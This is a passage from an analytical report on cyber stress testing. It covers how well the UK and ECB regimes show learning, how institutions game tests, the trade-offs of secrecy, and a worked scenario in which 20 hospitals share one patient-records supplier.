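CBEST, the UK's programme of live attack tests, has the longest public record of repeated testing. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments, and its list of weaknesses closely resembles the lists in two earlier reports.

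| Area | An earlier report | Report for CBEST's tenth anniversary | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Left where many staff could find them | Weak, or stored as plain text | Weak, or stored as plain text |
| Access | Accounts with more access than they need | Same | Same |
| Networks | Too little separation between systems | Same | Same |
| Software | Insecure settings | Insecure settings and missing patches | Insecure settings and missing patches |
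| Staff | Job adverts reveal technical details | Phishing and overshared details | Phishing and overshared details |
| Response | Too few specialists for complex incidents | Failure to contain testers after detecting them | Not listed |

The Bank of England gives some support to the view that firms don't learn, warning that quick fixes often leave the underlying causes in place. If testers find an administrator's password in a spreadsheet, the firm can delete the spreadsheet that afternoon, but staff will create another if they have no convenient and secure place to keep passwords.

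The reports may instead describe different firms facing harder tests. The Bank of England stated in the anniversary report that the findings referred only to the firms in the latest cycle. Testers also update their methods to imitate current attackers, and the Bank encourages firms to hire a different testing company each time. A firm could therefore improve a great deal between two tests and still fail to stop a more skilful team.

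The lists would also fail to show large improvements. The reports don't give the number of firms with each weakness, so "weak passwords" could stay on the list even if the number fell from ten firms to four. Improvements within a single firm can be hidden too, because testers need only one way in. If a firm fixes 990 of its 1,000 weak passwords, testers who find one of the other ten will still report the same weakness.

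Firms that had already been through CBEST may therefore have learned a lot. The recurring lists are stronger evidence that firms don't learn from each other's tests. The Bank publishes its findings so that firms outside the latest cycle can fix similar problems before they are tested. If many firms had done so, testers should have had more trouble finding passwords stored in plain text.

Firms' self-assessments have improved more clearly. Under CBEST, they rate how well they collect and use intelligence about attackers. In the anniversary report, running intelligence operations was among their weakest areas. In 2025 most firms rated it their strongest, and average scores exceeded their targets in every area. These ratings are at best evidence of learning, and the two cycles did not cover the same set of firms.

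Regulators could test the two readings against each other with data they probably already hold. For every firm that has taken CBEST more than once, they could publish the proportion of earlier weaknesses that the new testers found again. The 2025 report is a partial starting point because it is the first to count successful attack tactics. It lists 469, or about 36 per assessment. But a lower figure next year could mean stronger defences or less persistent testers.

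### What changed in 2026

In its July letter, the ECB asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October 2026, with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines. The short-term priorities included faster patching, better detection and closer checks on suppliers. Buch also recommended exercises on fast, high-volume attacks and said the ECB would compare the plans across banks.

A plan that a bank has sent to its supervisor counts as a plan on the ladder, whatever it promises. The plan may also displace other work. To free up staff, the ECB offered to consider adjusting its other demands case by case, including demands to fix some older weaknesses outside the priority areas. The ECB also postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. Abidi and colleagues used that questionnaire to measure spending, so researchers will have to wait longer to see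 whether the plans led to action.

Mills (2026) reports in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that large US banks had also worked on plans to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating through a large-scale attack. Regulators already require scenario planning, so some of this work would have happened anyway.

The year's tests and exercises, including the G7's simulation in May, may not have prompted these preparations, because bank executives were also hearing alarming news about AI at the time. Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April, and large banks helped to test it. The European Systemic Risk Board published its warning about frontier AI on the same day as the ECB's letter. In the week of Mills's report, researchers disclosed major flaws in a programming language that runs millions of websites. A bank that rewrote its recovery plan in late October could have been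 responding to any of these.

A comparison group can separate the effect of the test from the effect of the news. Suppose tested banks cut their average recovery time from 20 hours to 14 over the year, while similar untested banks cut theirs from 20 to 15. The news reached both groups, so the best estimate of the test's effect is the one-hour difference between them. Someone who looked only at the tested banks would attribute all six hours of improvement to the test.

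US banks are an imperfect comparison group for the ECB's letter. Pape reported in May that US regulators had set no formal expectations about AI and cyber risk (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). But the July request also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). If a European unit shares systems with its parent, the letter could lead to improvements in New York too. Small American banks have no such link, but they have little in common with the banks that the ECB supervises.

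### Where the evidence runs out

| Evidence | Step on the ladder | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of health exercises | Mostly learning, some plans | Often participants' views beforehand, or nothing |
| Manchester Arena staff | Learning, recalled after a real emergency | Staff who had not taken part in an exercise |
| UK rule changes in 2023 and 2025 | Plans | Earlier rules |
| ECB action plans and US banks' preparations | Plans | Nothing |
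| Sheltered Harbor | Action | Nothing |
| Acharya, Berger and Roman | Action | Untested banks |
| Kok and colleagues | Action | Untested banks |
| Abidi and colleagues, spending | Action | Other tested banks |
| Abidi and colleagues, recovery times | Performance in real incidents | Other tested banks |
| CBEST reports | Performance | Mostly different firms |

None of this evidence compares the later performance of institutions that took a cyber test with that of similar institutions that did not. The ECB came close to making such a comparison possible in 2024, when it required only some banks to carry out a real recovery. But it deliberately included the largest banks, so Abidi and colleagues could not treat the remaining banks as a fair comparison group. The ECB could have reserved places for the largest banks and filled the rest by lottery among banks of similar size and type, at almost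 no extra cost.

### A study that could settle the matter

A supervisor could build a better study into its next test by staggering participation:

1. **Fix the measures.** Before the test, the supervisor publishes what it will count, such as the hours each bank needs to restore a specified kind of system and the share of payments it can make meanwhile. Nobody can then pick the most flattering result afterwards.
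2. **Record a starting point.** Every bank carries out one short recovery.
3. **Draw lots.** The supervisor pairs similar banks. One bank in each pair takes the full test this year, and the other takes it next year.
4. **Check without warning.** About 12 months after the first group's test, and before the second group's, inspectors visit both groups. They choose a system on the day and ask staff to restore it on isolated machines, so that customers are not affected.
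5. **Compare.** The difference between the groups' improvements is the effect of the full test.

The check is unannounced because a bank could assemble its best engineers for a scheduled one. Checking after a year shows whether the improvement lasts. News about AI would affect both groups, so it would no longer distort the comparison.

The number of banks needed depends on how much recovery times vary:

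banks per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If recovery takes 20 hours on average with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 hours, detecting a five-hour improvement requires 63 banks in each group. With a starting measurement that had a correlation of 0.6 with the later result, 41 banks per group would be enough, or 82 in total, which is fewer than the ECB supervises.

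Recovery times from real incidents would be a much worse measure. In the data that Abidi and colleagues used, the standard deviation of recovery times before the test was more than three times the average, because a few incidents take far longer to recover from than the rest. Detecting a 25% improvement would require almost 3,000 banks per group. Reduced harm would be even harder to detect directly. If 5% of banks had a serious outage each year, each group of 41 would have about two, and we couldn't distinguish a halving of that number from chance.

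The study would leave the second group without the full test for a year, so the supervisor should immediately tell every bank about any urgent danger that the first group discovers. Banks also talk to one another and share suppliers, so some improvements would spread to the second group and make the test look less effective than it was. Placing banks that share a main supplier in the same group would reduce this problem.

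The Bank of England's 2027 AI test could be a first opportunity to measure whether testing changes what institutions do, although its earlier tests were voluntary and had so few participants that only a very large effect would have been detectable. The ECB is better placed because it already supervises enough banks and has made some of them demonstrate a recovery. If it ran another cyber stress test, it would mainly need to test the banks in random order and return unannounced a year later.

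## Gaming the scenario, and ways to limit it

Scenario gaming means improving a test result without improving resilience by the same amount. A bank that knows when inspectors will come and which system they will ask about can prepare for the inspection instead of an attack. A manager can do this in good faith, for example by moving engineers from an untested system to a tested one in the belief that the supervisor picked the more important system.

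Honest preparation also improves the result, but the benefit carries over to other systems. Suppose a bank needs 20 hours to restore its payment database, learns that the next test will cover it, and cuts the time to ten. If the bank did this by automating its restorations in general, a similar database outside the test might now take 11 hours instead of 20. If it did so by keeping a spare copy of the payment database ready for the test, the other database would still take 20. A supervisor could measure the difference:

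gaming gap = hours saved on the tested system − hours saved on a comparable untested system

The gap is one hour for the bank that automated its restorations and ten hours for the bank that prepared a spare copy. Some gap is good management if payments matter more than whatever the other database does.

In a cyber test, gaming can take at least six forms, and each has an innocent explanation that makes it hard to prove.

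| Form | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an easy scope | A bank offers its newest payment system for the test and leaves out a 30-year-old one | The new system handles more payments |
| Optimistic recovery times | Engineers write "12 hours" for a job that would take 20 | Nobody at the bank has ever had to do it |
| Preparing only for the announced scenario | A bank arranges a second cloud provider for one service | That service may be the most urgent |
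| Fielding the best team | The best engineers cancel their holidays for test week | The bank would call them in for a real attack too |
| Lobbying for a mild scenario | A trade body argues that a five-day outage is unrealistic | It may be right |
| Declining to volunteer | A bank with poor backups says it is too busy this year | It may be busy replacing the backups |

### Ten weaknesses and three repairs

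Suppose a firm has ten equally serious weaknesses and enough money to fix three before a test that checks three. If the supervisor announces which three, the firm fixes those and scores 100%, even though seven weaknesses remain. If the supervisor draws the three in secret, the firm passes all three checks in only one of the 120 possible draws.

| What the firm knows beforehand | Average score | Chance of passing all three checks | Weaknesses left |
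|---|---|---|---|
| The exact three | 100% | Certain | 7 |
| A shortlist of five that includes the three | 60% | 1 in 10 | 7 |
| Nothing | 30% | 1 in 120 | 7 |

The firm fixes three weaknesses in every case, so the announcement doesn't make it any less safe. The harm comes when others rely on the 100% result. A supervisor may move on to another firm, and the board may cut the security budget. An attacker with a capable AI model could check all ten weaknesses with little effort and would find seven open.

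A secret draw gives the right score on average but is unreliable for a single firm. This firm would fail all three checks in 35 of the 120 possible draws and pass two in 21, so a ranking based on one secret test would mostly reflect luck. If forty such firms each had a separate draw, their average score would usually fall within about seven percentage points of the true 30%.

Announcing the test can help if some weaknesses are more serious than others. A supervisor who knows which three are the most dangerous should probably name them and let every firm fix them. But the supervisor often doesn't know, and finding out is one reason to run the test.

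### How banks have gamed capital tests

Bank capital tests provide the best evidence of gaming because regulators publish detailed results. In the EU-wide tests, which the European Banking Authority coordinates, each bank uses its own models to project its losses in a common scenario, so a bank can adjust its model to get a better result. The ECB (2019) published an article arguing that this approach may be prone to gaming, although ECB staff review the projections of the banks they supervise.

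Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for such adjustments between the 2014 and 2016 tests:

1. They used the published results to estimate how each bank's projected loan losses depended on economic growth, unemployment and inflation. They did this separately for each test, which gave them an approximation of every bank's old and new model.
2. They applied both models to the same loans and the same scenario. Any difference in losses had to come from the change of model.
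3. They calculated how much each bank's losses would have changed because of the new scenario if the bank had kept its model.
4. They compared the two effects across 50 observations.

Model changes reduced losses most at the banks that the new scenario would have hurt most. If banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses in the 2016 test would have been higher by an average of 1.7% of their highest-quality capital. For the ten banks that benefited most from the changes, the figure was 15%.

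Investors seem to have noticed the model changes. Banks whose changes cut their projected losses more had higher share returns after the results came out, but the cost of insuring against their default also rose more. That cost should have fallen if investors had thought these banks were safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements.

This is good evidence that banks adjusted their models to suit the test, but some of the changes may have been genuine improvements. Banks whose models had underestimated losses most in 2014 tended to revise them to predict higher losses, and the models' overall accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, a shorter article by Niepmann and Stebunovs, describes some banks as "manipulating the results". That goes further than the evidence, because the researchers had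 to infer the models from outside and couldn't observe anyone's intentions.

Banks can also change what they own just before a test. Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025), in *Gaming the Test?*, compared 79 banks in the 2021 EU-wide test and 95 in the 2023 test with similar banks that were not tested. In the quarter before a test, the tested banks' capital ratios rose by about 0.2 percentage points relative to the others, mainly because they reduced their risky assets. The increase was as much as two percentage points among the 25% of banks that did worst in the test, while the banks that did best showed no significant change.

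The increase faded while the test was under way, as one would expect if banks were temporarily improving their figures for it. A standard measure of banks' cash and easily sold assets also fell by 30% over the preparation period, so banks apparently improved the figure the test would use by letting another worsen. The typical tested bank was still about 18 times as large as the untested banks, which weakens the comparison. Barbieri and colleagues adjusted for remaining differences and checked that the pattern went beyond the usual year-end changes banks make to improve their reported figures.

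They cite earlier American evidence of the same behaviour. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) compared tested and untested US banks and found signs that the tested ones managed their capital ratios before the tests. Tested banks also cut their dividends more, which may have made them safer by keeping money in the bank.

### When a test becomes predictable

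American banks can't adjust the Federal Reserve's models, which apply the same parameters to every bank, but they can learn what to expect from them. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared the losses the Fed projected for 18 banks in 2013 and 2014, by loan type. The correlation between the two years was 0.99, where 1 would mean that one year's losses perfectly predicted the next year's.

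Part of that correlation reflects size, because very large banks have very large losses every year. When Glasserman and Tangirala measured losses as a percentage of loans, the correlation fell but was still high, at 0.74, or 0.90 without one extreme value. Stock prices also did not react significantly to the size of the losses announced in 2014, which suggests that investors learned little from them.

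The two stress scenarios in the 2014 test exposed largely the same weaknesses, even though each was made up of 252 numbers (28 economic variables over nine quarters). On average across 30 banks, a bank's loss rates in one scenario explained 96% of the variation in its loss rates in the other. Bank of America's losses, for example, were a little over 25% worse in the harsher scenario for nearly every kind of loan.

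Predictable results make a stress test easier to game, but they don't prove gaming, since a bank whose loans barely change should get similar results each year. Glasserman and Tangirala worry that banks will learn to pass one particular test and take on new risks that are harder to detect. They recommend scenarios that differ in kind as well as in severity. For a cyber test, simulating one cloud outage and one case of corrupted records may reveal more than simulating a three-day and a five-day cloud outage.

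These studies all concern capital tests rather than cyber stress tests. Banks have less to gain from gaming a cyber test, because a poor result doesn't usually raise their capital requirements or become public. But gaming would be easier, since the main result is often the bank's own estimate of its recovery time. Outsiders couldn't repeat Niepmann and Stebunovs's calculation for the UK's cyber tests, because the Bank of England publishes only thematic findings.

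### What to keep secret

Secrecy can limit gaming, but it can also backfire. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that banks game the test if the regulator reveals how it will judge them. If the regulator keeps this secret, banks may avoid investments that would benefit society because they are afraid of failing.

An invented example shows how fear of failure works. A bank would earn £10 million from lending to small businesses if it then passed the test, and lose £30 million if the loans made it fail. It doesn't know how the regulator's model treats such loans and puts the chance of failure at 30%:

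expected gain = 0.7 × £10 million − 0.3 × £30 million = −£2 million

The bank doesn't lend, even though the loans would probably have passed. The regulator could make the test easier. If that cut the chance of failure to 20%, the expected gain would be £2 million and the bank would lend, but the test might also pass some loans that should fail. The regulator could instead reveal something about the model. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can still be the better choice, for instance when banks are very willing to take risks or when a shortage of capital would not be very costly.

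A cyber test could make banks too cautious in a similar way. A bank might want defensive AI that can disconnect an infected machine within seconds, but reject it because nobody knows whether the supervisor would count an automatic disconnection as good containment or as an outage. The test would then slow the bank's response to a real attack.

Openness also lets outsiders check regulators' models. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that secrecy prevents this, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate models could misdirect banks' resources. Openness is fairer too, since a bank that has to hold more capital because of a model can reasonably ask how the model works.

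The Federal Reserve has been growing more open about its stress-test models for several years. Until 2018 it described them only broadly, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). Under rules it introduced in 2019, it agreed to release more information on certain equations and show how the models treated hypothetical loans, but not to reveal the models completely.

In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing both its stress-test models and its scenarios for public comment. Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key* describes the appeal of a test that is easier to understand and harder to challenge in court, and lawmakers' objection that banks would get the answers in advance.

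The models were still out for comment in June 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) published that year's results for 32 large banks using largely unchanged models. In February its board had voted to keep the banks' stress capital buffers, the extra capital that depends on the test, at their existing levels until 2027. A better result in 2026 would not have lowered a bank's buffer, so that year's test is a poor guide to whether publishing the models leads to gaming. The 2027 test should be more informative if it sets new buffers. Researchers could check whether banks shift towards the kinds of loan the published models treat most leniently.

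Supervisors of cyber tests can avoid much of this dilemma by publishing the rules and keeping the details secret. Banks should know in advance when the clock starts, when a service counts as restored, what evidence they need and how the supervisor will treat an automatic disconnection. They don't need to know which database inspectors will choose or which supplier will fail. This also answers Kupiec's objection, because outsiders could examine the rules and the supervisor could release the details after the test.

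### Compulsory or voluntary

A compulsory test includes the institutions with the most to hide, but ENISA warns that they may treat it as a compliance exercise and not test their capabilities fully, to avoid sanctions. A hospital that fears a fine, for example, has good reason to submit a response approved by its lawyers and leave out the fact that its backup generator has never run for more than an hour.

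According to ENISA, voluntary tests encourage franker discussion and make institutions more willing to disclose weaknesses. But some institutions will not take part, the data may be incomplete, and participants may ignore the recommendations.

Voluntary participation can also distort the result, even if every firm answers honestly. Suppose 12 of a sector's 20 firms could restore payments on time. Ten of those 12 volunteer for the exercise, but only two of the other eight do. The supervisor finds that ten of the 12 participants, or 83%, met the deadline, although only 60% of the sector's firms could.

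The Bank of England invites all systemic firms, in rotation, to take part in its voluntary cyber stress tests. Rotation helps a little, because a firm that declines every time its turn comes will stand out. The Bank could also publish how many firms it invited and how many declined, which would take almost no effort and would not identify any firm.

Compulsory participation is probably better for the most important institutions, as long as the supervisor doesn't punish them for weaknesses they disclose. ENISA advises authorities to explain beforehand how they will use the results, which matters most when participants can't refuse.

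### Remedies and their costs

Unannounced variants are the simplest way to limit narrow preparation. The supervisor announces a theme, such as the loss of a cloud provider, and reveals on the day which services have stopped and whether the data is intact. The variants need to differ widely from one another, because a firm that knows the test will come from a short list can still prepare for most of it. They also allow less detailed analysis, since firms could not do the modelling from the Bank of England's 2024 test in an afternoon. A supervisor could keep a long announced test for that kind of analysis and add a short unannounced variant at the end.

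Supervisors can limit gaming during the test by drawing injects (new events introduced partway through) at random, so that a firm can't rehearse its answers. For example, a bank might learn on the second day that its defensive AI supplier has failed too, or that its crisis manager is unreachable. Losing the crisis manager would also show how much the bank's response depends on its best team. Random draws make results harder to compare, because a bank that draws an easy inject will look better than one that draws a hard one. Giving every bank the same random inject at the same moment solves this, but one unlucky draw can then leave a major weakness untested across the whole sector.

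The best check on optimistic recovery times is to have firms actually restore a system. The supervisor first collects every firm's estimates, then chooses some firms and systems at random and asks for a demonstration. Suppose 12 firms out of 40 have given estimates that are far too low. If the supervisor checks ten firms, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one of the 12. Each firm still has a 75% chance of not being selected, so the checks are better at showing that the estimates are unreliable than at identifying every firm responsible.

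The supervisor could also use the demonstrations to correct the remaining estimates. If the ten firms took on average 1.5 times as long as they had predicted, the supervisor could treat another firm's estimate of 12 hours as 18 until that firm proved otherwise. This would give careful firms a reason to volunteer for a demonstration. Demonstrations take engineers' time and pose some risk to live services, though restoring onto isolated machines reduces the risk.

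Generative AI has probably made demonstrations more valuable. Any firm can use a language model to write a detailed, convincing recovery plan in minutes, so a polished plan is now weaker evidence that experienced engineers have thought the problem through.

Comparing answers across firms costs much less, and research on bank lending suggests how it might work. Plosser and Santos (2014), whose findings Niepmann and Stebunovs summarise, examined American loans made jointly by several banks. Banks with little capital reported lower risks than the other lenders did, which would have improved their regulatory ratios. A cyber supervisor could likewise compare banks that rely on the same recovery company. If nine of them expect its help within two days and one expects it within four hours, the supervisor should ask to see that bank's contract.

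However, this comparison only catches firms that differ from the others. If all ten are too optimistic, they will all look reliable. The comparison may also lead firms to submit whatever they think their competitors will submit, and a bank that honestly reports a five-day recovery will face difficult questions.

A supervisor can use live attack tests on a random sample of firms to check claims it would have to take on trust in a questionnaire, such as "we would detect an intruder within an hour". The defenders shouldn't know a test is under way. Because of the cost and risk, the supervisor should save these tests for the claims the scenario depends on most. If every firm assumes its backups are out of an attacker's reach, testers could check this at three firms by trying to reach the backups without damaging them.

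**Separating learning from penalties** reduces the reward for gaming. A supervisor could have one team run the test and withhold individual banks' results from the team that sets their requirements. But scrutiny is probably one of the reasons banks spend more on security after a test, so complete separation would weaken that effect. A supervisor would also find it hard to defend doing nothing after learning that a large bank couldn't restore its payments.

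A better arrangement is for the supervisor to let firms disclose weaknesses without penalty, agree a deadline with them for fixing those weaknesses, and penalise missed deadlines and estimates that a firm knew to be false. Firms might disclose hundreds of trivial problems to protect themselves, so the supervisor would have to ask for the ten most serious. This arrangement would take more staff time than issuing a score, especially in sectors with many small institutions.

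### The supervisor has something to lose too

A supervisor that has overseen a sector for 20 years will look bad if half of the sector fails a stress test. It may therefore prefer a scenario that most firms can pass, or a report that gives themes but no numbers. The temptation is stronger when the test is voluntary, because firms that do badly may decline the next invitation. A supervisor that wants a larger budget or new powers may be biased the other way, because an alarming result would help it get them.

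There is some evidence of such bias in capital testing. According to Niepmann and Stebunovs, Bird and colleagues (2015) found that the Federal Reserve appeared to overstate the projected capital ratios of large banks and understate those of poorly capitalised ones. Banks with more flattering results were less likely to raise capital or cut dividends afterwards. The Fed's reasons are inferred, and it may have known things about the banks that the researchers didn't. But if the finding is right, a supervisor's wish to reassure can leave banks weaker than accurate results would.

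A supervisor can publish bad results more easily when it can also offer a solution. In the 2009 US bank capital test, the government was ready to support banks that needed more capital, and Glasserman and Tangirala note that people credit the published results with helping to restore confidence. A cyber supervisor has no comparable reserve of engineers or clean data. If it delays publication while firms make repairs, it should commit to a publication date before it sees the results.

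Some safeguards require few resources. Before the test, the supervisor can deposit a sealed copy of the scenario with an outside body, such as a national audit office, so that nobody can quietly soften it after hearing from the industry. The outside body could also randomly select the systems and injects. Afterwards, the supervisor can report how many firms missed the deadline at each severity level, without naming them. If every firm passed at every level, the supervisor should make the next test harder before telling the public that the sector is resilient.

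## A test for hospitals, worked from scope to follow-up

A health authority that copied a bank's test would need a different measure of harm, such as delayed care. A bank can usually make a missed payment the next day, but a stroke patient can't wait that long for treatment. An energy regulator would count the homes that lost power and the hours they went without it.

The institutions differ too. A large bank can employ hundreds of security specialists, while a rural hospital may have two people looking after all its computers. Health authorities may also lack data on hospitals' systems and have no power over their suppliers. Tully, Rao and colleagues wrote in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) that they knew of no American organisation, public or private, that could tell in near real time whether hospitals' systems were working. A central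 bank can lend a bank cash the same day, but no equivalent institution can supply a region with 200 nurses that quickly.

### How Europe tested its energy companies

The European Commission's *Presentation by the Commission of the final assessment of 2023 Stress Test* (2024) concluded a coordinated test of Europe's energy infrastructure. ENISA dates the test to 2024. In Belgium, the authority sent electricity and gas companies open-ended questions about preparation, response and recovery. The questions varied by type of company, but the metrics stayed the same, so the authority could give each company an average score.

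Comparison was still difficult because some companies did not own the infrastructure in the scenario and some were reluctant to share detailed security plans. An average score also lets good planning offset an inability to repair anything, although the Belgian authority found that repairs and fresh supplies were key in the most extreme scenarios. A power company may be waiting for a spare transformer, whereas a hospital without its patient records is more likely to run short of staff and beds. The hospital can send some patients to neighbouring hospitals if those are still operating.

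### ENISA's five steps

ENISA's handbook divides a cyber stress test into five steps:

1. **Define the scope.** The authority chooses the sector, the institutions, the objectives and the broad scenarios, and brings in outside experts.
2. **Design the test.** It refines the scenarios, writes the questionnaire, and sets the metrics and timetable.
3. **Run it.** It holds an opening workshop, answers questions, and explains who will see the results.
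4. **Analyse the answers.** It looks for weaknesses at single institutions and for shared suppliers, then discusses them privately with the participants.
5. **Follow up.** It makes recommendations with a timetable, checks progress, and records what to change in the next test.

The number of institutions affects all five steps. A test of 50 hospitals and clinics gives good statistics but needs generic questions. A test of five institutions can go into detail but may not reveal that most of the sector relies on one supplier.

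ENISA also works through an example in which ransomware locks a hospital's network and patient records. The attacker then takes control of connected medical devices, and finally floods the hospital's external network with traffic, which delays ambulance coordination. The scenario is good, but many of the suggested metrics, such as how many staff click on a fake phishing email, measure exposure. In the sample questionnaire, hospitals rate the risk to patients from 1 to 10. Different hospitals may rate the same risk differently, and nobody can add up the ratings to learn how many patients would go without a bed. The sample questions don't cover where patients would go if several hospitals failed together.

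### What past disruptions did to patients

On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted much of the computer system at Change Healthcare, an American company that checks patients' insurance, handles pharmacy transactions and sends hospitals' bills to insurers. The company processes 15 billion transactions a year, according to *AHA Survey* (American Hospital Association, 2024). Between 9 and 12 March, the association asked hospitals how the attack had affected them. Of the roughly 1,000 that answered, 74% reported direct effects on patient care. More than 80% reported effects on their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those said they were losing at least $1 million in revenue a day.

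Switching supplier was rarely a quick solution. Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack* reports that 67% of hospitals found it difficult or very difficult to switch, and that 81% called their workarounds only somewhat successful. The US government advanced $2.5 billion to health providers, according to SANS's *AHA Survey* (2024). The money eased the cash shortage but couldn't help hospitals get insurers' approval for patients' scans.

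These figures may be too high, because the association represents hospitals, which wanted help at the time, and the worst-affected may have been the most eager to answer. Even if the true figures were much lower, an attack on a company with no clinical role delayed care across the country. The association later explained that the effects varied with a hospital's cash reserves, its alternative suppliers and its reliance on Change (American Hospital Association). Testers can ask about all three in advance.

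The CrowdStrike failure gives a better idea of how long an accidental outage lasts. Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware. They found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they had data for, or 34%. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 directly concerned patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48 hours. External scans can't show whether staff found a way to keep working, and the researchers could not identify the purpose of many services.

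*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) provides the best evidence on deaths. It links ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack and took up to three weeks to recover.

Neprash and colleagues compared deaths among patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with deaths among patients who had left in the previous five weeks. They made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state and used the difference between the two results to estimate the attack's effect. The in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points from a base of about 3.7%, an increase of roughly a third. When they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison, the rise was 1.40 points. Without the two largest attacks,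 the estimates fell only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, though the first became less certain.

### Twenty hospitals and one supplier

This test is for a fictional region where all 20 hospitals buy their patient-records software from one supplier. The figures about the hospitals are illustrative.

The health authority starts with the services whose loss would harm patients most. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies and found two groups of patients at particular risk. Some have conditions such as strokes or major injuries, for which minutes matter. Others, such as people with cancer or diabetes, depend on digital systems for regular treatment and can deteriorate quickly without it. During one attack, visits to a cancer infusion centre initially fell by 63%. A single tolerance for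 disruption across the whole hospital would not suit either group.

| Essential service | Illustrative tolerance |
|---|---|
| Emergency care for strokes, cardiac arrests and major injuries | At most 15 extra minutes to reach a hospital that can treat the patient |
| Beds for emergency patients | A staffed bed for everyone who needs one, during at least three days without patient records |
| Medicines on the wards | At most one hour without a readable list of each patient's drugs and allergies |
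| Chemotherapy and radiotherapy | At most two days' delay |
| Routine appointments | At most three weeks' delay |

The authority then asks the hospitals, the ambulance service and their suppliers what these services depend on.

| What the service needs | Where it comes from | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | The supplier's data centre | Hospitals 1–12 |
| Patient records | The supplier's program on the hospital's own machines | Hospitals 13–20 |
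| Blood tests | One laboratory company | 15 hospitals |
| A live list of free beds | The supplier's data centre | Ambulance control, for all 20 hospitals |

The last row is the most worrying because, if the data centre fails, 12 hospitals will want to send patients elsewhere just as ambulance control becomes unable to see which beds are free. The laboratory should have its own test. Straw and colleagues cite reports that a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a British laboratory company, led to 170 cases of patient harm and one confirmed death.

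### Three levels of stress

| Level | Effect | Hospitals affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patient records are unavailable | One | Six hours |
| 2 | Patient records are unavailable and the latest backup is unusable | One | Three days |
| 3 | Same as level 2, with no warning | Hospitals 1–12 at once | At least three days, because the supplier can restore only four hospitals at a time |

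Six hours matches the usual recovery time after the CrowdStrike failure. Three days is severe by that standard but short for ransomware. At level 3, if each group of four hospitals takes three days to restore, the last group waits nine days.

The scenario doesn't mention AI, although the threat of simultaneous AI-enabled attacks is the reason for level 3. Attacks on several sites happened before capable models existed. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) counted 374 attacks on American health providers from 2016 to 2021 and found that the attacks became more likely to affect organisations with several facilities.

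From inside any one hospital, the first three days of level 3 look just like level 2, but at level 3 neighbouring hospitals are in trouble too.

### The questions, and proof of the answers

| Question for each hospital | Proof |
|---|---|
| How many emergency patients a day could you treat without records? | A timed two-hour drill on paper, including a night shift |
| How old is your last usable copy of the records? | The date of the last successful restoration |
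| Where would you send the patients you couldn't take? | Written agreement from each receiving hospital, with a number of beds |
| Who can order a diversion at 3 a.m.? | An unannounced phone call |
| What would you do if the supplier couldn't help for six days? | The supplier's contract and a written plan |

The drill should include junior doctors. Straw and colleagues describe doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems and struggled when they had to switch to paper.

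The agreements on beds are especially useful because the authority can add them up and find beds promised more than once. A hospital with 15 spare beds might honestly promise all 15 to each of four neighbours if each asked only about its own emergency.

Next, the authority draws five hospitals by lot for a restoration check. As with the random checks on banks, a small sample should be enough to reveal a widespread problem. Engineers restore the records of one ward on isolated machines, and a nurse and a pharmacist then look up 50 patients' drugs and allergies. For any of Hospitals 1–12, the supplier has to restore the records, because the hospital doesn't run its own copy.

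Working on isolated machines matters more for hospitals than for most industries, because a hospital can't close its emergency department to try out a backup. Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation and limited testing time among the constraints on critical infrastructure.

### Every hospital passes, and the region fails

Suppose each hospital has 265 staffed beds, of which 250 are full and 15 are free. Ambulances bring it 40 patients a day who need a bed. Without its records, it sends ten of those 40 elsewhere. An earlier version of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, found a similar drop, with attacked hospitals treating 26.2% fewer patients who arrived by ambulance.

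The authority can work out how long the region's free beds would last:

days until full = (working hospitals × free beds at each) ÷ (failed hospitals × patients each diverts a day)

If one hospital fails, it diverts ten patients a day, or 30 over three days. The other 19 hospitals have 285 free beds, so all 30 patients get one. The same is true whichever hospital fails, so all 20 pass level 2.

At level 3, eight working hospitals have 120 free beds, and the 12 failed ones divert 120 patients a day:

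(8 × 15) ÷ (12 × 10) = 1 day

After three days, 360 patients have needed one of the 120 beds, and 240 have gone without. The region misses its three-day tolerance by two days, even though every hospital gave an accurate answer about its own failure. With these figures, the region could cope with six failed hospitals for three days, but not seven.

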